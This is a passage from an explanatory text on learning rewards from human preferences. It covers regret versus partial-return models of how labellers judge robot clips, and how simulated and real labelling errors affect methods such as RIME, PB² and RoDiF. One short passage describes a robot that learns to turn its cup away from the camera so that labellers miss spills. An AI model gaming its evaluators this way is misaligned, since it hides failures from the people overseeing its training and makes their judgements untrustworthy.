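The *partial return* of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers tend to choose the segment with the higher partial return, and nearly all later methods kept this assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret* instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

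$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the return the robot would get from state $s$ onwards if it acted optimally. The bracketed term is the reward the robot collected during the segment plus the most it can still collect afterwards. A segment with no wrong moves has zero regret.

Suppose the tea robot starts in the hall. The most it can earn from there is 10 points, for delivering the tea. In segment A, it picks up a napkin behind the sofa for 2 points and gets stuck there permanently. In segment B, it crosses the open floor and stops beside the armchair, having earned nothing yet.

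| | Reward in the segment | Value of the end state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A (stuck behind the sofa) | 2 | 0 | 10 − (2 + 0) = 8 |
| Segment B (beside the armchair) | 0 | 10 | 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 |

According to the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller who judges by partial return would choose A 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret would choose A about 0.03% of the time. A researcher who treated partial return as the correct answer would conclude that the second labeller was almost always wrong.

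Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

In many tasks, partial return can't distinguish one short clip from another. If the robot loses one point per step until it arrives, two steps towards the armchair and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. Most moments in chess or football would also tie, because the score rarely changes. Regret may also explain why the contractors judging Enduro rewarded progress towards passing a car.

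### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted one or two, depending on the road surface. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants learned these values as amounts of money and steered the vehicle themselves before judging any segments. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

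The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers, along with participants who did badly on questions about the game or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They then calculated how well each model predicted answers that they had held back from the fitting:

| Model | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 |

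A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. Regret predicted the answers better but left a lot unexplained. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the total whatever the model predicts.

A second analysis looked at pairs with the same difference in partial return, so partial return alone would predict the same choice in every pair. People still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the vehicle's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. So the value of the start and end states affected their choices separately from the rewards in between.

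The regret model also needed fewer answers. When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, those learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 answers or more, the reward functions learned with either model always did.

These participants knew the reward function and had practised on the same map, so they knew roughly what the vehicle could achieve from each position, whereas someone watching an unfamiliar robot would have to guess. One participant interviewed by Lyu and colleagues stopped worrying about knocked-over cans. In terms of regret, he had learned that ending with the cans knocked over was worth more than he had thought.

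### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm fits a score to each step so that the trajectories' total scores predict people's preferences, and it treats these scores as rewards. If the preferences are based on regret, the scores that fit are the negative regrets of the steps, known as *optimal advantages*. The best action in any state scores zero, and every other action scores less.

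A robot that maximised these scores exactly would still behave well, since only the best actions avoid a loss. However, the scores depend on the layout of the house. If the owner moved the armchair, the score for turning left at the rug might be wrong, even though a reward for delivering tea would still be correct.

Comparing segments of equal length also doesn't show whether the learned reward is too high by the same amount at every step. Suppose each second of the trip should lose the robot one point, but the learned reward is two points too high per second. Both segments in a pair gain the same total, so the predicted answers don't change. But the robot earns a point for every second that it hasn't finished, so it will avoid reaching the armchair for as long as it can.

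Knox and colleagues ran into this problem with their first set of pairs, where the partial return model produced driving that was worse than choosing moves at random. To help that model, they collected more pairs, in which one of the two segments ended early. The comparison above includes these pairs, so partial return already had some help.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

In tasks that involve chance, a good decision can turn out badly, so Knox and colleagues define the regret of an action in these tasks as $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. Luck after the action does not affect its regret.

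In the earlier example of the rug, crossing saves time worth 2 points, and a spill costs 8. Whether crossing is a good idea depends on how slippery the rug is:

| | Spill one time in ten | Spill three times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from crossing | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Regret of crossing, with or without a spill | 0 | 0.4 |
| Regret of going round | 1.2 | 0 |

A labeller who judges outcomes and makes no mistakes prefers a clean crossing to going round the rug, and going round to a crossing with a spill. She gives the same answers for both rugs, so they don't show which rule is better. A labeller who judges by regret always prefers crossing the first rug, even with a spill, and going round the second, even when the alternative is a clean crossing. A single answer from her shows which action is better on average.

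Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments, preferences based on regret always identify the best policies, even if the labeller never makes a mistake, while preferences based on partial return sometimes don't. Regret therefore avoids the problem with error-free labellers described in the section on win rates.

Regret is also directly related to the quality of a policy, because the total regret of a complete trajectory, averaged over many rollouts, is the gap between the best possible expected return and the policy's own. The fast tea robot has an expected return of 4, and the careful one always earns 5. If careful driving is the best possible policy and the fast robot's spills are pure chance, every fast trip has a regret of 1, including the clean ones. Someone who judges by regret therefore always prefers the careful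 robot, while someone who judges by outcomes prefers the fast one in 75% of comparisons.

A person who judges a trajectory by regret is judging the decisions in it, which is close to judging the policy that made them. Contrastive preference learning, introduced in 2023, uses this connection to learn a policy from people's answers without first learning a reward. But a clip shows only the decisions that came up in it, so rare failures are still easy to miss.

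Judging by regret also requires knowledge that a clip doesn't supply, such as how often crossing the rug leads to a spill. The main argument for showing people trajectories was that they could evaluate what happened without predicting anything. If they judge by regret, they still have to estimate what else could have happened. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and that this assumption is less realistic for people with little expertise.

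It is also uncertain whether people disregard luck. The delivery game in the 2022 study involved no chance, so a good decision always led to a good result. Participants may have judged the vehicle's decisions or just noticed whether it ended up in a promising place. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two models and calls the second *change in expected return*. This second model adds the rewards in the segment to the value of the end state and subtracts the value of the start state. The two models give identical predictions when there is no chance, but they can differ when there is. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, only the second model scores the segment well, because the win improves the buyer's prospects even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

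### Training people to judge one way

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences fit a model, rather than look for the model that fits people best. They ran five experiments with games like the one above, and again taught participants the rewards first. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of two groups they tried to influence. The table covers the four experiments whose games involved no chance.

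| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Taught people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | yes, slightly | not significantly |

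In the first experiment, showing participants the numbers changed their answers, even though the researchers didn't tell them to use the numbers. In the second experiment, people learned to work out partial return or regret, studied an example, practised with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without any numbers on the screen.

Regret training did not carry over to the new game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret while learning new rules was too tiring, and participants trained on regret reported more difficulty staying focused than those trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained control group's answers already fitted the regret model better than the partial return group's answers fitted the partial return model after training. The control group's result supports the 2022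 finding with different people and a different game.

In the fourth experiment, the control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging roughly that.

The fifth experiment added chance, using tunnels that sent the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Each group again had ten people. The decision-making question did not significantly move answers towards regret. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage judgements by change in expected return. It did not significantly move answers that way, but it did move them towards regret. Because the groups were so small and this result was so unexpected, the experiment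 doesn't settle whether people judge decisions or outcomes when the two differ.

Making people's answers fit the model better usually also improved the learned reward. The main exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return and then judged segments in the same game. Their answers fit the model much better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from them led to good driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the general difficulty of recovering a reward from partial returns.

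The groups were small, and the researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the second experiment and 33 of 60 from the fourth, mostly to ensure that the rest understood the game. In the second experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may therefore have helped people understand the game as well as changing how they judged it.

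The researchers' stated aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. In these experiments, the researchers decided what participants should want by giving them the rewards. But a robot's owner has her own views on spills and delays, and teaching her a formula might change those views as well as how she expresses them.

### When the interface displays the return

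The first of these experiments affects how to interpret a study by Cao and colleagues. Volunteers in that study compared animations of a robot arm opening a window and sometimes preferred the segment with the lower displayed return. Cao and colleagues had not expected people to judge by return alone.

A displayed number influences people even without instructions, so the answers that went against it are more informative than those that agreed with it. Answers against the number might have been more common if it had been hidden, but there was no comparison group that didn't see it.

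The volunteers' reasons are also unknown. The task's own reward depends on how far the window has moved and how close the robot's hand is to the handle, and it is low if the window is far from open or the hand is far from the handle. If the displayed number came from this reward, a clip in which the hand slipped off after pushing the window most of the way could have a low total. A volunteer who chose that clip might reasonably have preferred it because the window was nearly open, or might have pressed the wrong key.

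The display probably made the answers more useful to the algorithm, which assumes that people compare partial returns. But a designer who needs to ask people for their preferences usually has no correct reward to display.

### Complete trips and different aims

The regret and partial return models predict the same choice when the task is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The starting values cancel out, and no reward remains to be earned after either segment. Showing complete trajectories from the same starting state therefore removes this source of misunderstanding in deterministic tasks, although it takes much longer than showing short clips.

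Racing is a good example of why the end of a clip matters. A driver who brakes late covers more track over the next second or two, but may leave the corner more slowly and lose time on the straight. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 complete recordings from *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game, by lap time, which produced 1,429 preferences. A lap of the track takes about four and a half minutes, so a two-second clip would show less than 1% of it. Since lap times determined every preference, the data don't show how well people can judge a race by watching.

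People who watch complete laps can still want different kinds of driving. Muslimani and colleagues also ranked recordings of races against other cars by how aggressive or timid the driving was, using collisions, overtaking attempts and how often the car left the track. From 118 preferences, their method learned one reward for each style. The aggressive reward gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and hardly penalised collisions, while the timid reward gave overtaking no weight and collisions a penalty of 2.4. Agents trained on the aggressive reward overtook and crashed more often than those trained on the timid one.

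Working out another person's aims from her choices is hard even for specialists. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to set the eight weights of a lunar lander reward function so that the function agreed with an expert's choices between video clips. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips, saw the expert's choice for each pair, and knew that she cared most about landing on the target pad. Five participants saw the returns their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score for how well the resulting ranking agreed with the expert's.

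Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, and those trained on the second group's rewards in 63%. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. Participants without the score changed their weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times.

### What a video leaves out

Labellers may also miss part of what happened, because a video shows a trip from one position and leaves out much of what the robot's sensors record. Suppose the camera follows the tea robot from behind, and half of its spills run down the front of the cup, out of view. The fast robot spills on 25% of trips, but labellers would see a spill on only 12.5%. Its average return would appear to be 0.875 × 6 + 0.125 × (−2) = 5, the same as the careful robot's, when it is really 4.

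Training can make the problem worse. If the robot's sensors record which way the cup tilts, the learned reward may come to penalise only spills that face the camera. The robot could then get more reward by turning the cup away from the camera than by keeping it level. It would look more successful to labellers without spilling any less.

Good behaviour can also look bad on camera. Suppose the robot takes a long detour because its battery is too low for the ramp. A labeller who doesn't know about the battery thinks the robot wasted a minute. If she judges by regret, she compares the trip with a shorter one that was never possible. The regret model assumes that she knows how the world responds to each action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related model, proposed by Marklund and Van Roy in 2024, that doesn't make this assumption, but leave it for future work.

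Luck is hard to see for a similar reason. A video of a clean crossing looks the same whether the rug causes a spill one time in ten or three times in ten. To judge the decision, the labeller needs to know the risk, either from watching many crossings or from being told.

A designer could give the labeller facts she would otherwise have to guess by adding a second camera, or by showing beside the video the battery level and how much tea is left in the cup. However, if displayed facts influence people as displayed returns do, she may pay more attention to the amount of tea than to the cat that the robot nearly hit.

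## How much do labelling errors harm what the agent learns?

Some answers that contradict a reward function reflect a different criterion, but others are mistakes. The harm from these mistakes depends on how often people make them and on which pairs they get wrong.

### Slips, close calls and bias

The tea robot's labeller may occasionally press the wrong key. Such *random slips* are equally likely on every pair, and they cancel out over many answers if they are independent and happen less than half the time. With a 10% slip rate, the majority of three answers about a pair is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong 0.09% of the time. Labellers rarely judge the same pair nine times, but fitting one learned reward to many related pairs has a similar effect.

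Other errors occur mostly on *near-equal pairs*. If the labeller tosses a coin whenever two trips are within half a point of each other, her answers on those pairs average out to an even split, which is nearly right. With more answers, comparisons with a third trip can even reveal the order of two trips she can't tell apart. For example, she can't distinguish a trip worth 7 from one worth 7.2, but she reliably prefers the 7.2 trip to one worth 6.6, and tosses a coin between the 7 and 6.6 trips.

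*Systematic bias* doesn't average out. If the camera hides spills on the front of the cup, more answers only narrow the algorithm's estimate around the wrong reward.

### What a 10% slip rate does to the learned reward

Let $p$ be the probability that the labeller truly prefers the first trip, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that she then gives the opposite answer. The algorithm sees the first trip win with probability

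$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$$

With a slip rate of 10%, this is $0.1+0.8p$, so complete certainty looks like 90%. A standard Bradley-Terry fit takes the observed share at face value and infers a smaller difference in score:

| True difference in score | True preference | Observed preference | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.776 |
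| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.833 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 2.189 |

The better trip still gets the higher score, but large differences shrink much more than small ones, which can reverse the ranking of two policies. The fast tea robot beats the careful one by 1 point on the 75% of trips when it doesn't spill and loses by 7 on the rest, so it averages 1 point less. The fitted differences are 0.776 and 2.189, which make the fast robot look slightly better, since 0.75 × 0.776 − 0.25 × 2.189 = 0.035. More answers won't fix this unless the algorithm allows for slips. If the designer knows that the slip rate is 10%, she can fit $0.1+0.8P$ to the answers instead of $P$. Christiano and colleagues make the same correction for a slip rate of 5% by assuming that 10% of answers are random.

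Slips also make each answer less informative. An answer with slip rate $\varepsilon$ carries at most $1-H(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $H$ is again entropy. This maximum is 1 bit without slips, 0.53 bits at a slip rate of 10%, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%.

The damage can grow when the agent plans ahead. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is off by $\delta$ per step on average, estimates of a policy's long-run value are off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that limit is 100 times the average error per step.

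### Six simulated labellers

Measuring these effects requires many training runs with known errors, so researchers usually simulate the labeller. The standard set of simulated labellers comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*. Each is a program that can see the task's true reward:

- *Oracle* always chooses the segment with the higher total reward.
- *Stoc* chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
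- *Mistake* reverses 10% of the oracle's answers.
- *Skip* declines to answer if both segments earn too little.
- *Equal* calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment.
- *Myopic* gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues tested a modernised version of Christiano and colleagues' method and PEBBLE, which lets the agent explore without any reward before the first query. They used two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries worked better than perfect answers to every query.

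Stoc's errors follow exactly the model that the algorithms fit, so they should do no harm with unlimited answers, but they evidently do harm with a few hundred or a few thousand.

Lee and colleagues show their results as graphs, but Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with most of the same labellers and printed the averages over five runs:

| Simulated labeller | Two-legged walker, return | Four-legged robot, return | Pressing a button, success |
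|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% |
| Mistake (10%) | 749 | 292 | 93% |

Returns varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 200, so only the four-legged robot's drop under Mistake is striking. Myopic did surprisingly little harm for a systematic bias, perhaps because the end of a walking clip usually looks like the rest of it. A myopic labeller would do more damage with the tea robot, because she would ignore any spill early in the clip.

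### Filtering and reversing suspect answers

RIME builds on PEBBLE and tries to find the wrong answers. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. An answer that still looks very unlikely after some training is therefore suspect. The procedure goes like this:

1. *Warm start.* While the agent explores, it earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The program trains the learned reward to predict this bonus, so that it doesn't start from random values.
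2. *Measure surprise.* After each round of queries, the program calculates the loss of every stored answer.
3. *Keep* the answers whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. *Reverse* the answers whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gave them a probability of less than one in a thousand.
5. *Leave out* the rest, refit the learned reward, and check all the answers again after the next round.

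If the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 61%, it gives every reversed answer at most 39%, so a lower threshold between the two separates them. In practice the program estimates this threshold from the largest loss among the answers it used last time. It also adds a margin that shrinks during training, because the model can at first give correct answers about new behaviour a low probability. With 30% of answers reversed, the threshold on the walking task ended up excluding answers with a predicted probability below 38%. The moving threshold gave a return of 741, compared with 468 for the best of five fixed ones.

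All the errors in the next table were simulated reversals. The first three columns of results use the same number of answers for each task:

| Share of answers reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30%, twice as many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker return, PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 | 431 |
| Walker return, RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Button success, PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| Button success, RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 80% |

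The gains are large, but at high error rates they depend on extra answers. In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of answers for all methods once the error rate reached 20%, and for a hammering task they quadrupled it at 30%. Without the extra answers at a 30% error rate, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on the hammering and four-legged tasks.

At an error rate of 45%, the walker still did poorly with ten times as many answers, its return rising only from 164 to 313. This is unsurprising given the information limit, because ten thousand answers with 45% random errors carry at most 72 bits, fewer than the 119 bits that a thousand answers can carry with 30% errors.

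Simpler remedies had mixed results. One drops a growing share of the most surprising answers, up to 30%. With 30% of answers reversed, it reached 74% success on the button task, close to RIME's 80%, though its limit happened to equal the true error rate. *Label smoothing*, which records a preference as 0.95 instead of 1, reached only 28%, and Lee and colleagues had also found its benefit marginal. Unlike the correction for slips described above, it changes the answers instead of the model. Smoothing turns an observed preference of 90% into 86%, so the fitted differences shrink even further.

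A preference model usually learns most from answers it did not predict, but filtering treats those answers as likely errors. Suppose the tea robot's model has learned only that progress is good, and the owner then starts to reject fast trips with spills. The program may mistake her answers for errors and leave them out or reverse them. Filtering also tends to miss errors that come from a consistent bias, because the model soon learns to predict them. If most labellers can't see spills on the front of the cup, the filter will tend to accept their answers and treat those of the one labeller who can see the spills as errors.

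Some later methods apply similar ideas to answers from AI models. *Preference VLM* (2025) has a vision-language model judge the pairs and sorts its answers with two thresholds like RIME's. It sends people a random sample of the uncertain answers between the thresholds, as far as the budget allows. *TREND* (2025) adds expert demonstrations and reports an improvement of more than 40% in the success rate for opening a drawer. The labelling errors in that experiment came from a vision-language model, so they were neither random reversals nor human mistakes.

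### Allowing some answers to be wrong

An algorithm can also tolerate errors without deciding which answers are wrong. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) takes this approach, partly because filters like RIME's require either assumptions about correct answers or additional training. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the same approach to *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by refining random noise step by step.

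RoDiF adjusts a trained policy directly, without a learned reward. It treats each answer as a test, which a candidate policy passes if, compared with the original policy, it favours the preferred actions more than the rejected ones. If a policy had to pass every test, a single wrong answer could exclude the right policy. RoDiF only requires it to pass a share $1-\gamma$ of them, where $\gamma$ is the designer's estimate of the highest possible error rate, not the discount factor. If one of three answers is wrong, the right policy still passes the other two tests and is not excluded. To make training possible, RoDiF replaces pass and fail with a smooth score, and the training signal weakens once the total score is high enough.

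Vatsa and colleagues tested whether preferences could steer a robot arm towards one of several ways of doing a task, such as passing obstacles on the left. They generated the pairs from trajectories of the desired and undesired kinds. The labelling errors were also simulated, by reversing some answers at random. The table gives the share of runs that passed on the left, which was 20% before training. CPO, IPO and SimPO are other methods that train a policy directly from preferences.

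| Answers reversed | RoDiF | CPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 69% | 63% | 43% |
| 20% | 86% | 70% | 47% | 9% |
| 30% | 84% | 71% | 58% | 21% |

RoDiF did best throughout, but its lead over CPO was largest when there were no labelling errors, so the lead doesn't come from tolerating errors better. Results on other tasks were weaker. When the arm had to sort blocks in a preferred order, the share of correct runs rose from 23% to 38% with no labelling errors and to 33% with 30% of answers reversed.

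The method also needs a good guess of the error rate, since $\gamma$ should match or slightly exceed it. On two of the five tasks, including the one in the table, Vatsa and colleagues set $\gamma$ according to the error rate they had chosen themselves. A designer with real labellers doesn't know that rate. Disagreement between labellers gives her only a minimum for it, so she could still set $\gamma$ too low.

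### Avoiding pairs that people can't tell apart

If people err mostly on close pairs, a designer could show them clearer ones. A single agent makes this difficult because its trips become more alike as it improves. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, therefore train three agents at once:

1. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward.
2. Two others earn an additional bonus for being recognisable. A separate network looks at a state and guesses which agent visited it, and the bonus is higher when it guesses correctly with confidence.
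3. An agent gets this bonus only while its return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't become distinctive by doing the task badly.
4. The labeller compares segments from different agents, and all three agents learn from the updated reward.

After each update, the program briefly switches the bonus off so that the agents can first adapt to the new reward.

In the experiments, a program answered at random whenever two segments' returns were within a set percentage of each other. With no random answers, PB² did about as well as QPA, a strong method that trains only one agent. With the threshold set at 10%, PB² scored about 750 on the walking task, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. Because PB² had no clear advantage with perfect answers, its lead at 10% is fairly good evidence that it helps with this kind of error.

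It is less clear whether this would help people. The agents earn their bonus for visiting different states, but the simulated labeller errs when the returns are similar. Two tea robots that pass the sofa on opposite sides look very different, but if both trips are worth 6 points, the simulated labeller still answers at random. A person would see the difference but might still not know which trip is better.

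Pairs that are easier to judge can also be less informative. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs the learned reward was unsure about produced more ties than other methods, but also better policies.

Letting people answer "equal" may be an easier remedy. In B-Pref, the Equal labeller called close pairs ties, and performance didn't suffer. In PB², the simulated labeller had to choose even when pairs were similar, and PEBBLE did badly. A coin toss gives the same training signal as a tie on average, but adds noise. The two studies defined "close" differently and weren't designed for this comparison, so this is only weak evidence that allowing ties helps. The remedy also depends on people recognising when they are guessing.

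### Do simulated errors resemble human ones?

Cheng and colleagues trained RIME on both simulated and human errors, but on different tasks. For the human errors, they recruited five students who knew nothing about robotics and told them only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. Each student gave 100 answers per method, and the pairs from RIME and PEBBLE were shuffled so that the students didn't know which method they were teaching. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

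If those errors had been random reversals, 100 answers would have carried at most about three bits, enough to choose between eight possibilities. That seems far too little to teach a backflip, even with a head start from exploration. The students probably erred mostly on close pairs, or preferred something other than the experts' reward that also led to backflips. Either way, a simulation with 40% random errors would have poorly predicted what the robot could learn from their answers. Reversing 40% of a program's answers at random on the same task and comparing the results would test this directly.

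Two experiments described earlier also trained the same method on answers from people and from a program, but the program made no deliberate errors. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. If random slips alone caused the difference, half the efficiency would correspond to a slip rate of about 11%. But in two tasks people's answers worked better than the program's, which slips can't explain. Taranovic and colleagues deliberately used accurate scripted answers in most experiments, so those results don't show how well PAWS copes with errors.

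Human answers can contradict the reward even more often than the students' did. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined existing human preferences for a task in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The answers contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. To study the effect, the researchers randomly reversed answers in a different task, which used the four-legged robot. All the preference-based methods got worse as the share of reversed answers approached 50%. The researchers concluded that the quality of the human answers was the main limit on their method's performance in the pen task.

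However, random reversals may be the wrong model for those answers. People who guessed on every pair would contradict the reward about half the time, but these answers contradicted it 60% of the time. In a small dataset, the difference could be chance. If it isn't, people were consistently judging by some other criterion, and collecting more of the same answers would teach the robot hand to meet that criterion instead.
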